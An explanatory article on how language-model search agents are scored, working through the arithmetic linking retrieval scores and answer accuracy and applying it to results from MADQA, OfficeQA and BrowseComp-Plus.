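# Retrieval quality and answer correctness in language-model agents: evidence found but answers wrong, and answers right without the evidence

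## How search agents are scored, and what a gap between two averages shows

A search agent is a language model that repeatedly calls search or file-reading tools before it answers a question. People use these agents to search the web, a company's archive or the files on a laptop. Researchers usually score them on both retrieval, which is how much of the material supporting the correct answer the agent found, and accuracy, which is the share of questions it answered correctly. The two scores often rise and fall together, but they can diverge, because an agent can find the right file and still answer incorrectly, or answer correctly without finding the file.

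The retrieval average and accuracy can't by themselves show why one is higher than the other. Natural explanations are that the agent reasons badly over what it finds, if retrieval is higher, or that the model already knew the answers, if accuracy is higher. Either may be true in a particular case, but explaining why the averages don't establish it takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

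### What the agent does, and what counts as evidence

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. At each turn the model receives a context containing its instructions, the question, and everything it has written and the tools have returned so far. It then writes either a tool call or a final answer. If it writes a tool call, the surrounding software (the "harness") runs it and adds the result to the context before the next turn. The model decides when to stop. In the paper's harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made about 17 searches per question on one benchmark and about 42 on a harder one.

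Retrieval is scored against a question's evidence set, which is the files, pages or documents that annotators marked as supporting the reference answer. On the open web, it is hard to measure retrieval separately from the rest of the system. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) therefore starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, and supplies a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to search. Automated mining proposed the supporting documents, people verified them, and web searches added distracting documents that look relevant. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can change either the search tool or the model, keep the other the same, and see how the scores change. The benchmark also has a stricter class than evidence documents, called gold documents, each of which contains enough information to derive the answer.

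An evidence set records one way to support the answer, but there may be others. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of questions about a collection of PDFs. Its annotators had to list the smallest set of pages sufficient to answer each question, and when the same evidence appeared twice, they recorded only one occurrence. An agent that reads the other copy gets no retrieval credit for it, even though the evidence is the same.

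### Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy

Suppose someone asks an agent how much their rent went up in March. The evidence set consists of the lease, which states the old rent, and the landlord's notice, which states the new one. The agent's searches return four files: the lease, the notice, a bank statement and an electricity bill.

Precision is the share of retrieved items that belong to the evidence set, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the evidence set that the agent retrieved, here 2/2 = 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

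F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 1 / 1.50 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that returns every file on the laptop has perfect recall but a very low F1, because its precision is so low. Benchmarks such as MADQA compute F1 for each question and then average over questions.

Accuracy is the share of questions whose final answer a judge accepts, and the judge is usually another language model. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses a typical judge, which receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns yes or no. The judge is not given a record of which files the agent read, so a lucky guess and a careful derivation get the same score. The MADQA team compared its judge with people on 200 answers and found that it accepted 98% of the answers people accepted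 and none of the answers they rejected. That is good enough for ranking systems, but a 2% error can matter when measuring something that occurs in only a few percent of questions.

There is a further choice hidden in the word "retrieved". A search may return a file that the agent never reads, and the agent may read a file that it never mentions. Say the agent in the rent example opens the notice and the bank statement, and names only the notice in its answer. One run then has three different retrieval scores, depending on the state of the file that the score counts:

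| What the score counts | Files | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved (a search returned it) | lease, notice, bank statement, electricity bill | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Opened (the agent read it) | notice, bank statement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cited (the answer names it) | notice | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The agent may well be right. If the bank statement shows February's payment, the agent can get the old rent from it and do the subtraction without opening the lease.

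Published benchmarks measure retrieval quality differently. Under the official BrowseComp-Plus protocol, which *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) follows, evidence recall counts the evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point in its run, while MADQA's page F1 counts the pages that the agent cites. The two scores are therefore not comparable, even where both are called retrieval quality. Recall can also count a document when the agent never saw the relevant sentence in it. In CORE, for example, each search shows the agent only one short snippet per passage.

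Roh and Han give some idea of how often an agent retrieves passages without opening them. Their search tool returns five passages as short snippets, and a separate action opens the full text of a passage. They ran GPT-5 mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets of questions that require combining several facts. It answered without opening anything on 215 questions from HotpotQA, 261 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 617 from MuSiQue, and was right on 58.1%, 42.1% and 22.5% of them, respectively. These answers did not necessarily come from memory, since a snippet sometimes contains the answer. The model also chose when to answer without opening a passage, and it may have done so more readily on easy questions.

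Retrieval and citation are connected by a small identity, which Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, uses to find out where evidence gets lost:

citation recall = retrieval recall × utilization

Utilization here is the number of evidence files the agent cited divided by the number it retrieved. In the rent example that gives 1 × 1/2 = 0.50, so all the loss happened after the search. Chaganti found that most of the loss happened during the search when a small model wrote cited research briefs from a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. Citation recall stayed near 0.40 regardless of how much of each source the model saw. Every needed paper was in the collection, but the searches returned fewer than half of them, and the model cited most of what they returned.

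### Memory and grounding

A language model can state many facts from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up. These facts are its parametric knowledge. To estimate how much of a benchmark this knowledge covers, researchers run a closed-book test, in which the model answers the same questions without any search tools or documents.

The results vary a lot between benchmarks. On MADQA, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports that six models, told to guess when unsure, answered between 9.1% and 15.2% of questions correctly. About 3 percentage points of that came from lucky guesses on yes/no and two-option questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, Vuong and colleagues removed the tools from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for search, and its accuracy fell from 80.12% to 4.58%. The model therefore needs the document collection for most of its correct answers on that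 benchmark.

A closed-book test shows what a model could have answered from memory, but not how it produced its answer when it had documents. An answer is grounded if it depends on the retrieved evidence, meaning that different evidence would have led to a different answer. Inspecting a single run cannot establish this, because it shows only what happened with the evidence the agent actually retrieved. An agent that could answer from memory might still search, find a page that agrees and cite it. All its scores would look perfect, even though its answer might have been the same without the page.

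A citation check does not solve this problem. Chaganti measures faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. With 1,500 characters of each source shown, faithfulness was 0.58 both when the model received the papers from the evidence set and when it relied on search results. Its recall of the evidence set was 0.60 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. So a cited source can support a claim without being one the annotators listed, and neither score shows whether the model needed the source to write the claim.

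### Four outcomes per question

Now take one question at a time, and suppose there is a rule for saying whether the agent found the evidence it needed. For a question that needs two files, the rule might be that both turned up in its searches. The answer is right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Let the letters stand for the share of all questions with each outcome:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
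|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | found and right: *b* | found but wrong: *w* | *h* |
| Evidence not found | right without the evidence: *r* | neither found nor right: *n* | 1 − *h* |
| Total | *a* | 1 − *a* | 1 |

The share of questions whose evidence the agent found is *h*, and accuracy is *a*. Reading along the first row and down the first column,

*h* = *b* + *w*  and  *a* = *b* + *r*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *b*:

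*h* − *a* = *w* − *r*

The gap between the two averages is the share of questions where the agent found the evidence but answered wrong, minus the share where it answered right without the evidence. The gap alone doesn't show how large either share is. It is zero when both shares are zero, but also when both are large and equal.

Two agents can both score *h* = *a* = 0.6 on the same ten questions for different reasons. Suppose both find the evidence on questions 1 to 6. The first agent answers exactly those six correctly. The second answers questions 5 to 10 correctly, so it gets four of its six evidence-backed questions wrong (1 to 4) and four of its six correct answers come without the evidence (7 to 10). A results table would show 60% and 60% for both agents, but the first could improve only by searching better, while the second could also improve by making better use of the evidence it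 finds.

Two is the smallest overlap possible here, since six and six make twelve and there are only ten questions. The same reasoning gives bounds in general. The share *r* cannot exceed *a*, because these answers are all correct, and it cannot exceed 1 − *h*, because their evidence is all missing. It also cannot be less than *a* − *h*, because at most *h* of the correct answers can come with evidence. So

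max(0, *a* − *h*) ≤ *r* ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *h*)

and, by the same argument with the roles exchanged, *w* lies between max(0, *h* − *a*) and min(*h*, 1 − *a*). For the ten questions, both run from 0 to 0.4.

The gap between the two averages does set a minimum for how often the agent is right without the evidence. If accuracy (*a*) is 0.6 and the agent found the evidence on only 0.4 of questions (*h*), at least 0.2 of all questions must be right without it. The true share could be as high as 0.6, which would mean that every correct answer was given without the evidence. The interval between these bounds is as wide as the smallest of *h*, 1 − *h*, *a* and 1 − *a*. It is narrow when either score is near 0 or 1, and widest when both are near one half. The averages are therefore least informative for middling scores, where it would be most useful to know what is going wrong.

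A medical study shows how the identity can serve as a check on published numbers. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler arrangement in which one search puts passages into the prompt and the model answers from them. On 59 questions about clinical guidelines, their best system retrieved a passage containing the answer for 57.6% of questions and had an accuracy of 71%. They also sorted the questions into four groups much like those above:

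| Group in RAG-X | Share of the 59 questions |
|---|---|
| Effective use (answer retrieved, model used it) | 49.2% |
| Information blindness (answer retrieved, model did not use it) | 8.5% |
| Lucky guess (answer not retrieved, response correct anyway) | 33.9% |
| Correct rejection (the remainder) | about 8.5% |

The second and third groups differ from *w* and *r* because they depend on a score for how closely the response adheres to the retrieved passages, with a cut-off at 0.7, and a response can adhere to a passage and be wrong. If the groups were *w* and *r*, the gap *h* − *a* would be 8.5 − 33.9, or about −25 points, but it is about −14. Counting effective use and lucky guesses as the correct answers would put accuracy at 83%, well above the measured 71%.

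So, despite its name, the 33.9% is not the share of questions the model got right without the evidence. The two averages imply only that the model did this on between 8 and 25 of the 59 questions. The true share could be close to 33.9%, since the same model got 35% of these questions right closed-book and so may have answered many from memory. The published figures aren't enough to determine the exact number, but cross-tabulating two measurements the study already had for each question would give it.

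The four counts show how often each outcome occurs, but not why. An agent can find the evidence and still be scored wrong because it never opened the file, misread it, or gave a correct answer that the judge marked wrong. It can be right without finding the listed evidence because the model knew the answer, guessed, or read a bank statement that no annotator had listed. Even when an agent finds the evidence and answers correctly, it may not have used that evidence to answer.

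### Why F1 is a poor stand-in for *h*

All of this assumed that *h* was available. Often it isn't, and accuracy is compared with average F1 instead. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, makes this comparison for agents answering questions about a person's files. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, while F1 measures how closely two lists of files match, so they measure different things even though both run from 0 to 1.

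In a hypothetical test, an agent faces ten questions, each of which needs exactly one file. It opens five files every time, always including the needed one, and answers six questions correctly. Accuracy is therefore 0.60. Scored on opened files, precision is 1/5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.33 on every question, and so is the average. The agent found the evidence for every question, so *h* is 1, and its only failures are the four questions it got wrong with the needed file open. Someone who mistook F1 for *h* would wrongly conclude that the agent answered at least 27% of the questions correctly without the evidence, and might suspect the model of answering from memory.

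The low F1 comes entirely from the four extra files. Writing F1 in terms of counts makes this easier to see:

F1 = 2 × (evidence files found) / (files counted + size of the evidence set)

An agent that opens *k* files and always finds the one it needs has an F1 of 2/(*k* + 1), which is 0.33 for five files and 0.18 for ten. Opening a few extra files as a precaution is sensible and does no obvious harm to the answer, but it lowers F1 sharply. The design of the search tool can also lower F1. Each search in Roh and Han's setup returns five passages, so if every returned passage counts, a perfect first search on a question with two supporting passages cannot score above 4/7, or 0.57.

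F1 can also err in the other direction, making retrieval look better than it was. Suppose each of ten questions needs two files, and the agent always finds one of them and opens nothing else. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, but *h* is 0 because the agent never has both files. If it gets three questions right, all three answers are right without the full evidence. The gap between an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.3 could be mistaken for good retrieval followed by bad reasoning.

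Average recall is a better stand-in for *h* than F1 because it doesn't penalize extra files, but it isn't the same as *h*. It overstates *h* in the second example, where average recall is 0.5 and *h* is 0. It understates *h* when documents can substitute for one another. This happened when Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions transferred to ClimbMix, a web collection of 553 million documents. Accuracy was 68.42% and evidence recall was 20.44%. If *h* were 20.44%, at least 48% of the questions would have been answered correctly without the evidence.

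Vuong and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, that many ClimbMix documents state the same facts. The annotators marked 6,695 relevant documents for the 57 questions, about 117 per question, including verified duplicates. An agent can miss four fifths of these documents and still read everything it needs. The closed-book figure of 4.58% also makes it look unlikely that memory contributed much, although that figure comes from a different model and the full set of 830 questions. A closed-book run of GPT-5.4 on the same 57 questions would test this more directly.

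Measuring *h* itself requires deciding, for each question, whether the agent retrieved enough evidence. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) does this for systems that retrieve from stored records, using a language-model judge on one benchmark and fixed checks on another. It reports coverage, the fraction of questions with sufficient retrieved evidence, and utilization, here meaning accuracy on those questions (Chaganti uses the same term for a measure about citations). Coverage is *h*, and utilization is *b*/*h*. Together with overall accuracy, they fill in the whole table: *b* is coverage times utilization, *w* is coverage minus *b*, and *r* is overall accuracy minus *b*.

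On the first of the two benchmarks, MemoryAgentBench, coverage ranged from 19.07% to 45.29% across systems, while utilization varied less, from 80.00% to 89.71%. The system with the highest coverage found sufficient evidence but answered wrongly on at most about 9% of all questions, and it lacked sufficient evidence on nearly 55%. Most of the loss was therefore in retrieval. Utilization can't be used to rank how well the systems use evidence, because each system's figure comes from its own set of covered questions.

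## MADQA: the right document, the right page and the right answer

MADQA reports both document-level and page-level retrieval scores for the same runs. The choice of score can change whether an agent seems to find the evidence more often or less often than it answers correctly.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* introduced the MADQA benchmark in March 2026. It has 2,250 human-written questions about 800 real PDFs, including tax filings, court forms, yearbooks and restaurant menus. The PDFs total 18,619 pages, and the longest has 859. For 82.7% of the questions, the evidence is in one place. The others require several pages, from one or more documents. One question asks for the total excess permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single report covers the whole period, so the agent has to find the 2018 and 2019 reports and add up the figures.

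Most of the agents in the study use keyword search. The model writes a query, and the search engine returns images of the five best-matching pages. The model can repeat this until it answers or reaches ten turns. Its answer must include citations, each naming a file and a page. The agents don't open pages in a separate step, so "retrieved" and "opened" mean the same thing for them. MADQA calculates both of its evidence scores, Page F1 and Doc F1, from the citations alone.

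### Two scores from the same citations

In the earlier question about the rent, the old rent might be on page 4 of the lease and the new rent on page 1 of the landlord's notice. Suppose the agent answers correctly but cites page 1 of both documents. One of its two cited pages is right, and it has cited one of the two pages it needed, so Page F1 is 0.50. Doc F1 is calculated without page numbers, so it is 1 because both documents are right.

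Here are some of the results on the 500 test questions, in percent:

| System | Accuracy | Page F1 | Doc F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with OpenAI File Search | 50.0 | 28.5 | 68.5 |
| M3DocRAG | 61.6 | 68.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2, keyword search | 67.8 | 67.6 | 83.7 |
| Claude agent with Semtools | 72.6 | 51.1 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, keyword search | 80.6 | 79.1 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, keyword search | 82.2 | 78.5 | 90.2 |
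| People, keyword search | 82.2 | 79.3 | 93.4 |

File Search is OpenAI's ready-made service for searching uploaded documents. With it, GPT-5.2's accuracy is 21.5 points above its Page F1 and 18.5 points below its Doc F1. Someone who saw only the page score might suspect the model of answering from memory, while someone who saw only the document score might conclude from the same answers and citations that it finds the evidence and then reasons badly.

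Doc F1 is higher than accuracy for all 28 automated systems in the main results, but Page F1 is higher than accuracy for only 11. Finding the right document is easier than finding the right page, especially when the document has hundreds of pages.

File Search probably has a low Page F1 because the model can't always tell which page a passage came from. The service cuts documents into chunks and passes some of them to the model, and the MADQA team asked for page numbers only where the model could identify them from the context. A model that reads the right passage without a page number can therefore answer correctly and still score zero on Page F1. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also have Page F1 scores of about 29 with File Search, but 74.2 and 67.6 with keyword search, where every result is a specific page of a specific file. The Claude agent with Semtools, which searches text converted from the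 PDFs, has the same 21.5-point gap as GPT-5.2 with File Search.

Recursive language models (RLMs), another group in the study, also work on converted text. They write code to go through a long text and call a language model on parts of it. The team inserted page markers into the text for these systems, and their Page F1 stayed within 5 points of their accuracy.

Newer results fit this explanation only in part. In *DocPilot*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested systems built on GPT-5.4 on MADQA's 200 development questions and gave them the relevant documents directly. File Search had an accuracy of 65.1 and a Page F1 of 64.5, so it can produce usable page citations, at least when it is given few documents. An RLM had an accuracy of 60.5 but a Page F1 of only 22.1, a gap of 38 points, even though it did not have to find the documents. Mapping each chunk the model received back to its page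 would show whether these systems lacked the evidence or only the page number.

Unlike the cases above, where answers were grounded but badly cited, M3DocRAG has a higher Page F1 than accuracy. It retrieves page images and passes them to a fairly small model, so weak reading could plausibly explain the gap, but so could partial credit. Citing only one of two needed pages still earns an F1 of 0.67. A system that did this on every multi-page question (17.3% of the benchmark) would gain about 11 points of Page F1 without ever having the full evidence. M3DocRAG's Page F1 is less than 7 points above its accuracy, and it answered only about a third of the multi-page questions correctly.

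For the best agents, accuracy and Page F1 are nearly equal. Because both are averages, they don't show how often an agent finds the evidence but answers wrongly, or answers correctly without the evidence. It therefore helps that the team also classified each wrong answer.

### Sorting the wrong answers

The sorting covers 17 keyword-search agents, which gave 3,273 wrong answers between them. A language model judged whether each answer was right, and fixed rules, based on the two F1 scores, then assigned each wrong answer to a type:

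| Type of error | Rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | Doc F1 is zero | 1,167 | 35.7% |
| Right page, wrong answer | Page F1 is above zero | 941 | 28.8% |
| Right document, wrong page | Doc F1 is above zero, Page F1 is zero | 753 | 23.0% |
| Refusal | the response is empty | 412 | 12.6% |

Weak models account for most of the errors in these totals. GPT-4.1 Nano refused to answer 48.2% of the test questions, and its roughly 240 refusals make up more than half of the total for all 17 agents. GLM-4.6V Flash, a small open model, cited the wrong document on 36.0% of all questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 21.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the wrong document on only 4.0%, but on 8.6% it cited a correct page and still answered wrongly.

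A model that rarely finds the right page has few chances to misread it, so this does not show that strong models are worse at reading.

The names of the error types also imply more than the rules can show. The team describes a wrong-document error as one where the system never retrieved the right document, but the rule checks only what the system cited. Suppose a search returns five pages, including the right one, and the agent uses and cites one of the other four. The rule counts this as a retrieval failure, although the search worked and the agent picked the wrong page. It also counts a retrieval failure when an agent finds a second copy of the evidence that the annotators didn't list and then misreads it.

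The automatic rule can also make the opposite error, because it classifies a wrong answer as "right page, wrong answer" if even one citation is correct. The team gives an example from people who answered the same questions with the same search engine. One participant, asked whether a sodium level was within the normal range, found the test result but not the separate page with the normal range. The team describes this as incomplete retrieval, but the rule would classify it as a comprehension failure if the participant cited the page with the result.

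A clearer comprehension error came from a question about which types of pants an organization does not allow. The participant found the right section of the dress code, which contained all the evidence needed, but overlooked the "not" and listed the pants the organization does allow.

The team could sort the wrong answers more accurately by whether all the needed pages had appeared in the search results, instead of by citations. This would separate failed searches from cases where the agent chose badly from good results. The team already has the data, because its analysis of search logs tracks, search by search, whether the right document and the right page had turned up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro eventually found the right document in over 90% of the cases where their first query missed it.

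### Is the bottleneck finding or reading?

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* gives two different answers about what the main bottleneck is. It says alongside its main results that "retrieval—not reasoning—remains the primary bottleneck", but alongside its error breakdown that "retrieval is largely solved for top systems", which leaves answer extraction as the bottleneck.

People given the right pages answered 99.4% of the questions correctly. With the search engine, people and the best agent both reached 82.2%, so the team attributes the difference of about 17 points to retrieval. The 99.4% result is good evidence that the questions can be answered from the marked pages, but weaker evidence about what goes wrong in a search. When people used the search engine, they cited a right page and still answered wrongly on 9.4% of questions, which is more than half of all their errors. Most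 of those errors must also have disappeared when people were given the pages, since only 0.6% of answers were still wrong. Giving people the right pages spares them the search, but it also tells them where to look and removes distractions, so the 17-point difference includes all of these effects.

They also measure them in people. Showing that retrieval is what holds models back would require giving the models the right pages too, and the study has no such score for its agents. The closest result on MADQA comes from Liang and colleagues, who supplied the right documents but didn't identify the right pages. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 86.7% with GPT-5.4, and a keyword-search agent reached 61.5% with the same model. With only 200 questions, these figures are uncertain by 5 to 7 points, but the difference between them is about 25 points. So a lot still depends on what the system does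 once it has the right document, including finding and reading the right page.

The second statement holds for top systems if "retrieval" means finding the document, but the case for it is much weaker if "retrieval" means finding the page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got roughly 19% of the questions wrong. It cited the wrong document on 4.0% of questions, and on 8.6% it made comprehension errors, meaning it cited a right page but still answered incorrectly. On the remaining 6 or 7%, it cited the wrong page of the right document or gave no answer. Failures without a right page therefore make up about 10% of questions, slightly more than the 8.6% with one. Because the sorting is rough, finding and reading seem to matter about equally for this model.

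Gemini 3 Pro's results were similar. People and Gemini had the same accuracy, but people solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. On those 54, 43% of Gemini's errors were wrong documents and another 43% were comprehension errors. People had answered the same questions with the same search engine, so the engine could reach the evidence, and better queries might have helped Gemini.

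In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, the slides for their ICML talk on MADQA, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) compare GPT-5.2 under two search arrangements. Its accuracy was 50.0% with File Search and 67.8% when it could search repeatedly by keyword. The model was the same in both cases, so the 18-point difference must come from better search or better access to page images. Weaker search arrangements therefore lower accuracy, even if finding the evidence is no longer the main problem for the best agents.

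### Guessing without the documents

On MADQA's closed-book test, the six models scored an average of 11.2%, ranging from 9.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.2% for GPT-5. The models had instructions to pick at random on yes/no questions, but some of their correct answers clearly came from memory. GPT-5, for instance, correctly gave 1934 as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened.

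The team attributes about 3 of the 11 points to chance and about 8 to memory, but this split is uncertain. For each model, the team estimated chance as half of the yes/no and two-option questions that the model got right. Random guessing would get half of *all* such questions right, but the team classified only the correct guesses. Correct guesses on these questions make up about 6 points on average. If a model did no better than random guessing, all 6 would be luck, and memory would account for about 5 points. The team states that the models did better than 50% on these questions, so memory probably accounts for between 5 and 8 points.

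Either way, the test puts an upper limit on how much of an agent's accuracy could come from memory alone. With keyword search, GPT-5 answered 77.7% of the questions correctly. Even if those include every question it could guess without the documents, it answered more than 62% of all the questions correctly only when it had the documents.

The closed-book test is also evidence against memory as the explanation for the File Search scores. With File Search, GPT-5 Mini scored 48.5% on accuracy and 29.0% on Page F1, a gap of 19.5 points. It answered only 9.5% of questions correctly without the documents. Memory could explain part of the gap, but lost page numbers remain the better explanation for most of it.

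But GPT-5 could be right without the annotated evidence more than 15.2% of the time. An agent can also find the answer in a copy that the annotations don't list, or combine a fact it remembers with one it found. It might even recognize a half-remembered answer when it appears on a page. Comparing each closed-book guess with the pages GPT-5 retrieved for the same question would show whether the questions it can guess are the ones it gets right without the evidence.

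### OfficeQA, where memory helps much less

Models have much lower closed-book scores on OfficeQA, a benchmark from the software company Databricks. Its 246 questions concern about 89,000 pages of U.S. Treasury Bulletins, and most require finding figures in tables and calculating with them. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA*, models answered about 2% of the questions correctly without the documents.

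The score is low partly because Databricks tried to remove every question that a model could answer from memory or with a web search. The removed questions even included a statistical test comparing bond interest rates during and after the Second World War, because a model had memorized the historical rates and computed the right result. The 2% is therefore a good reason to rule out memory as an explanation for most correct answers on OfficeQA, but it doesn't mean that models have learned less about Treasury documents than about MADQA's PDFs.

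Databricks also ran a test that MADQA lacks, in which it gave models the exact pages they needed. GPT-5.1 answered only about 38% of the questions correctly from the original PDF pages, and about 70% when Databricks' software had first converted the pages into structured text. A retrieval score would have been perfect in both cases because the evidence was the same. The difference of more than 30 points depended on whether the model could make out the tables. About 13% of the questions also need a web search, and the models had no search tool in this test, so some of the remaining errors were not failures of reading or reasoning.

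An agent can score higher than the same model given the right pages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 57% when given the converted pages it needed, but about 67% as an agent that had to find them in the whole converted collection. The agent could run code and search the web, which evidently more than made up for having to find the pages.

Scores have since risen, mostly on harder versions of the benchmark. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) uses 133 questions. The leading models of March 2026 answered fewer than 5% of them from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. Agents given the documents averaged 34.1%, and none reached 50%. GPT-5.5 reached 50% in May, according to OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026).

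In *Our data engine outperforms frontier models in grounded reasoning*, Bozhinov reports scores of 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.65% for the system from his own company, Parsewise. He also argues that his system found better answers than the official ones on 15 of the 133 questions, which would raise its score to 69.92%. Parsewise would benefit from that revision, but the complaint is plausible because the Treasury often revised its figures in later issues, so the same quantity can have several published values. If he is right, those 15 answers are counted as wrong in the official score even though the agent found the evidence and read it correctly.

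The newest version has 90 questions about a different collection, the U.S. government's accounts from 1793 to 2024. Databricks again removed questions that models could answer from memory or the web alone. In Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, four leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% in their makers' agent software. The same models scored up to 60% in Databricks' agent software, and the winning team in a competition scored 63.3%.

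## Six agents on BrowseComp-Plus: retrieval and correctness question by question

MADQA's automatic error types depend on what an agent cites, so they can't be used to distinguish a failed search from a poor choice among good results. Search logs make it possible to separate the two. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and recorded every document that each search returned. They could then check, for each question, whether an agent had retrieved a gold document and whether its answer was right.

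### What the labels mean

BrowseComp-Plus came out in August 2025 and has 830 questions. To build its document collection, the team gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and told it to find web pages supporting each clue. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passages that supported each clue, looked for missing pages, and dropped questions whose evidence stayed incomplete. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, and 2.9 of those are gold.

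One question in *BrowseComp-Plus* asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread". The page with the publication is a gold document because it contains the title. The assistant professor's staff page is an evidence document but not a gold one, because it confirms a clue without giving the answer.

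Liu and colleagues describe a gold document as sufficient to derive the answer. The annotators used a slightly weaker rule and marked documents that directly contain the answer, even if they don't show that it is the right one. For example, someone who finds the bread paper among fifty other papers about food still has to check who wrote it.

### Six agents with the same search engine

All six models have downloadable weights and used the same two tools. One tool searches the collection and returns five documents, showing up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each. It ranks them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches queries to documents by meaning. The other tool opens a full document. Each run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

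| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Gold recall (%) | Runs without an answer (%) | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 12.8 | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 38.0 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 1.3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 16.5 | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 9.8 | 14 |

Gold recall is the average share of a question's gold documents that the agent's searches returned, whether or not the agent opened them. It is higher than accuracy for every agent, by 4.6 points (GLM 5.1) to 14.0 points (gpt-oss-120b).

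These differences understate how often an agent had the answer in its search results and still failed. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, points out that the same answer usually appears in more than one document (the median is two), and that any one of them is enough. Agents retrieved at least one gold document on 59.6% to 86.0% of questions, and the other figures imply that the lowest share belongs to gpt-oss-120b and the highest to GLM 5.1. Accuracy is below these shares by about 22 points for gpt-oss-120b and 12 for GLM 5.1.

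The least accurate agent also searched the most. When agents disagreed on a question, those that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average than those that got it wrong. An agent can stop searching once it has found its answer, while one that hasn't keeps going, so this difference doesn't mean that searching does harm.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

When an agent gets a question wrong, Liu and colleagues call the failure a retrieval gap if the agent retrieved no gold document and a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. A run that ends without an answer counts as wrong and is classified the same way.

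Retrieval gaps make up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors for five of the six agents. Kimi K2.6 is the exception, with 48.0% retrieval gaps and 52.0% utilization gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro is less than a percentage point behind Kimi in accuracy, but most of its errors are retrieval gaps. Liu and colleagues conclude that two agents with nearly the same score can need opposite fixes, since Kimi needs to use evidence better and DeepSeek needs to search better.

 

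Converted into counts, the percentages show how close the two agents are:

| Outcome (of 830 questions) | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 574 | 569 |
| Wrong answer, gold document retrieved | 90 | 88 to 126 |
| Wrong answer, no gold document retrieved | 29 | 129 to 167 |
| No answer | 137 | 6 |

DeepSeek's figures are ranges because they come from the 51.6% to 64.1% given for the five agents together. The two agents may well have given wrong answers about equally often after retrieving a gold document. They clearly differed when they hadn't retrieved one. Kimi usually continued until its run ended without an answer, as it did on 94 of its 123 retrieval gaps, while DeepSeek nearly always answered anyway, incorrectly.

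Unfinished runs matter even more for Tongyi DeepResearch. It gave no answer on 315 questions, mostly because search results had filled its context window. Without those runs, the share of retrieval gaps among its errors falls from 56.9% to 39.0%. The counts imply that about 194 of the 315 runs had retrieved no gold document. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the many unfinished runs that had already retrieved one, but removing those runs would raise the share. Tongyi was right in 84.1% of the runs it finished, partly because those questions were easier. The other five agents scored 10.5% to 59.0% on the questions it left unfinished.

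Liu and colleagues split each gap further. A retrieval gap is "directional" if the agent retrieved no evidence document, and "last-hop" if it retrieved some evidence but no gold document. On the bread question, an agent that found the professor's staff page but not the paper would have a last-hop gap. Directional gaps are more common for every agent, making up 55% to 67% of retrieval gaps.

Liu and colleagues divide utilization gaps by whether the agent retrieved all of the gold documents or only some. Kimi had retrieved all of them in 71.4% of its utilization gaps, which they call true extraction failures. For gpt-oss-120b, 43.2% were "boundary" cases with only some of the gold documents, and they take this as a sign that its retrieval failures are undercounted. That is doubtful if the missing document was another copy of the answer. An agent can also retrieve every gold document and still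 lack the staff page it needs to pick the right paper. Checking whether the agent had evidence for every clue would be more informative, and the annotators marked the passages that support each one.

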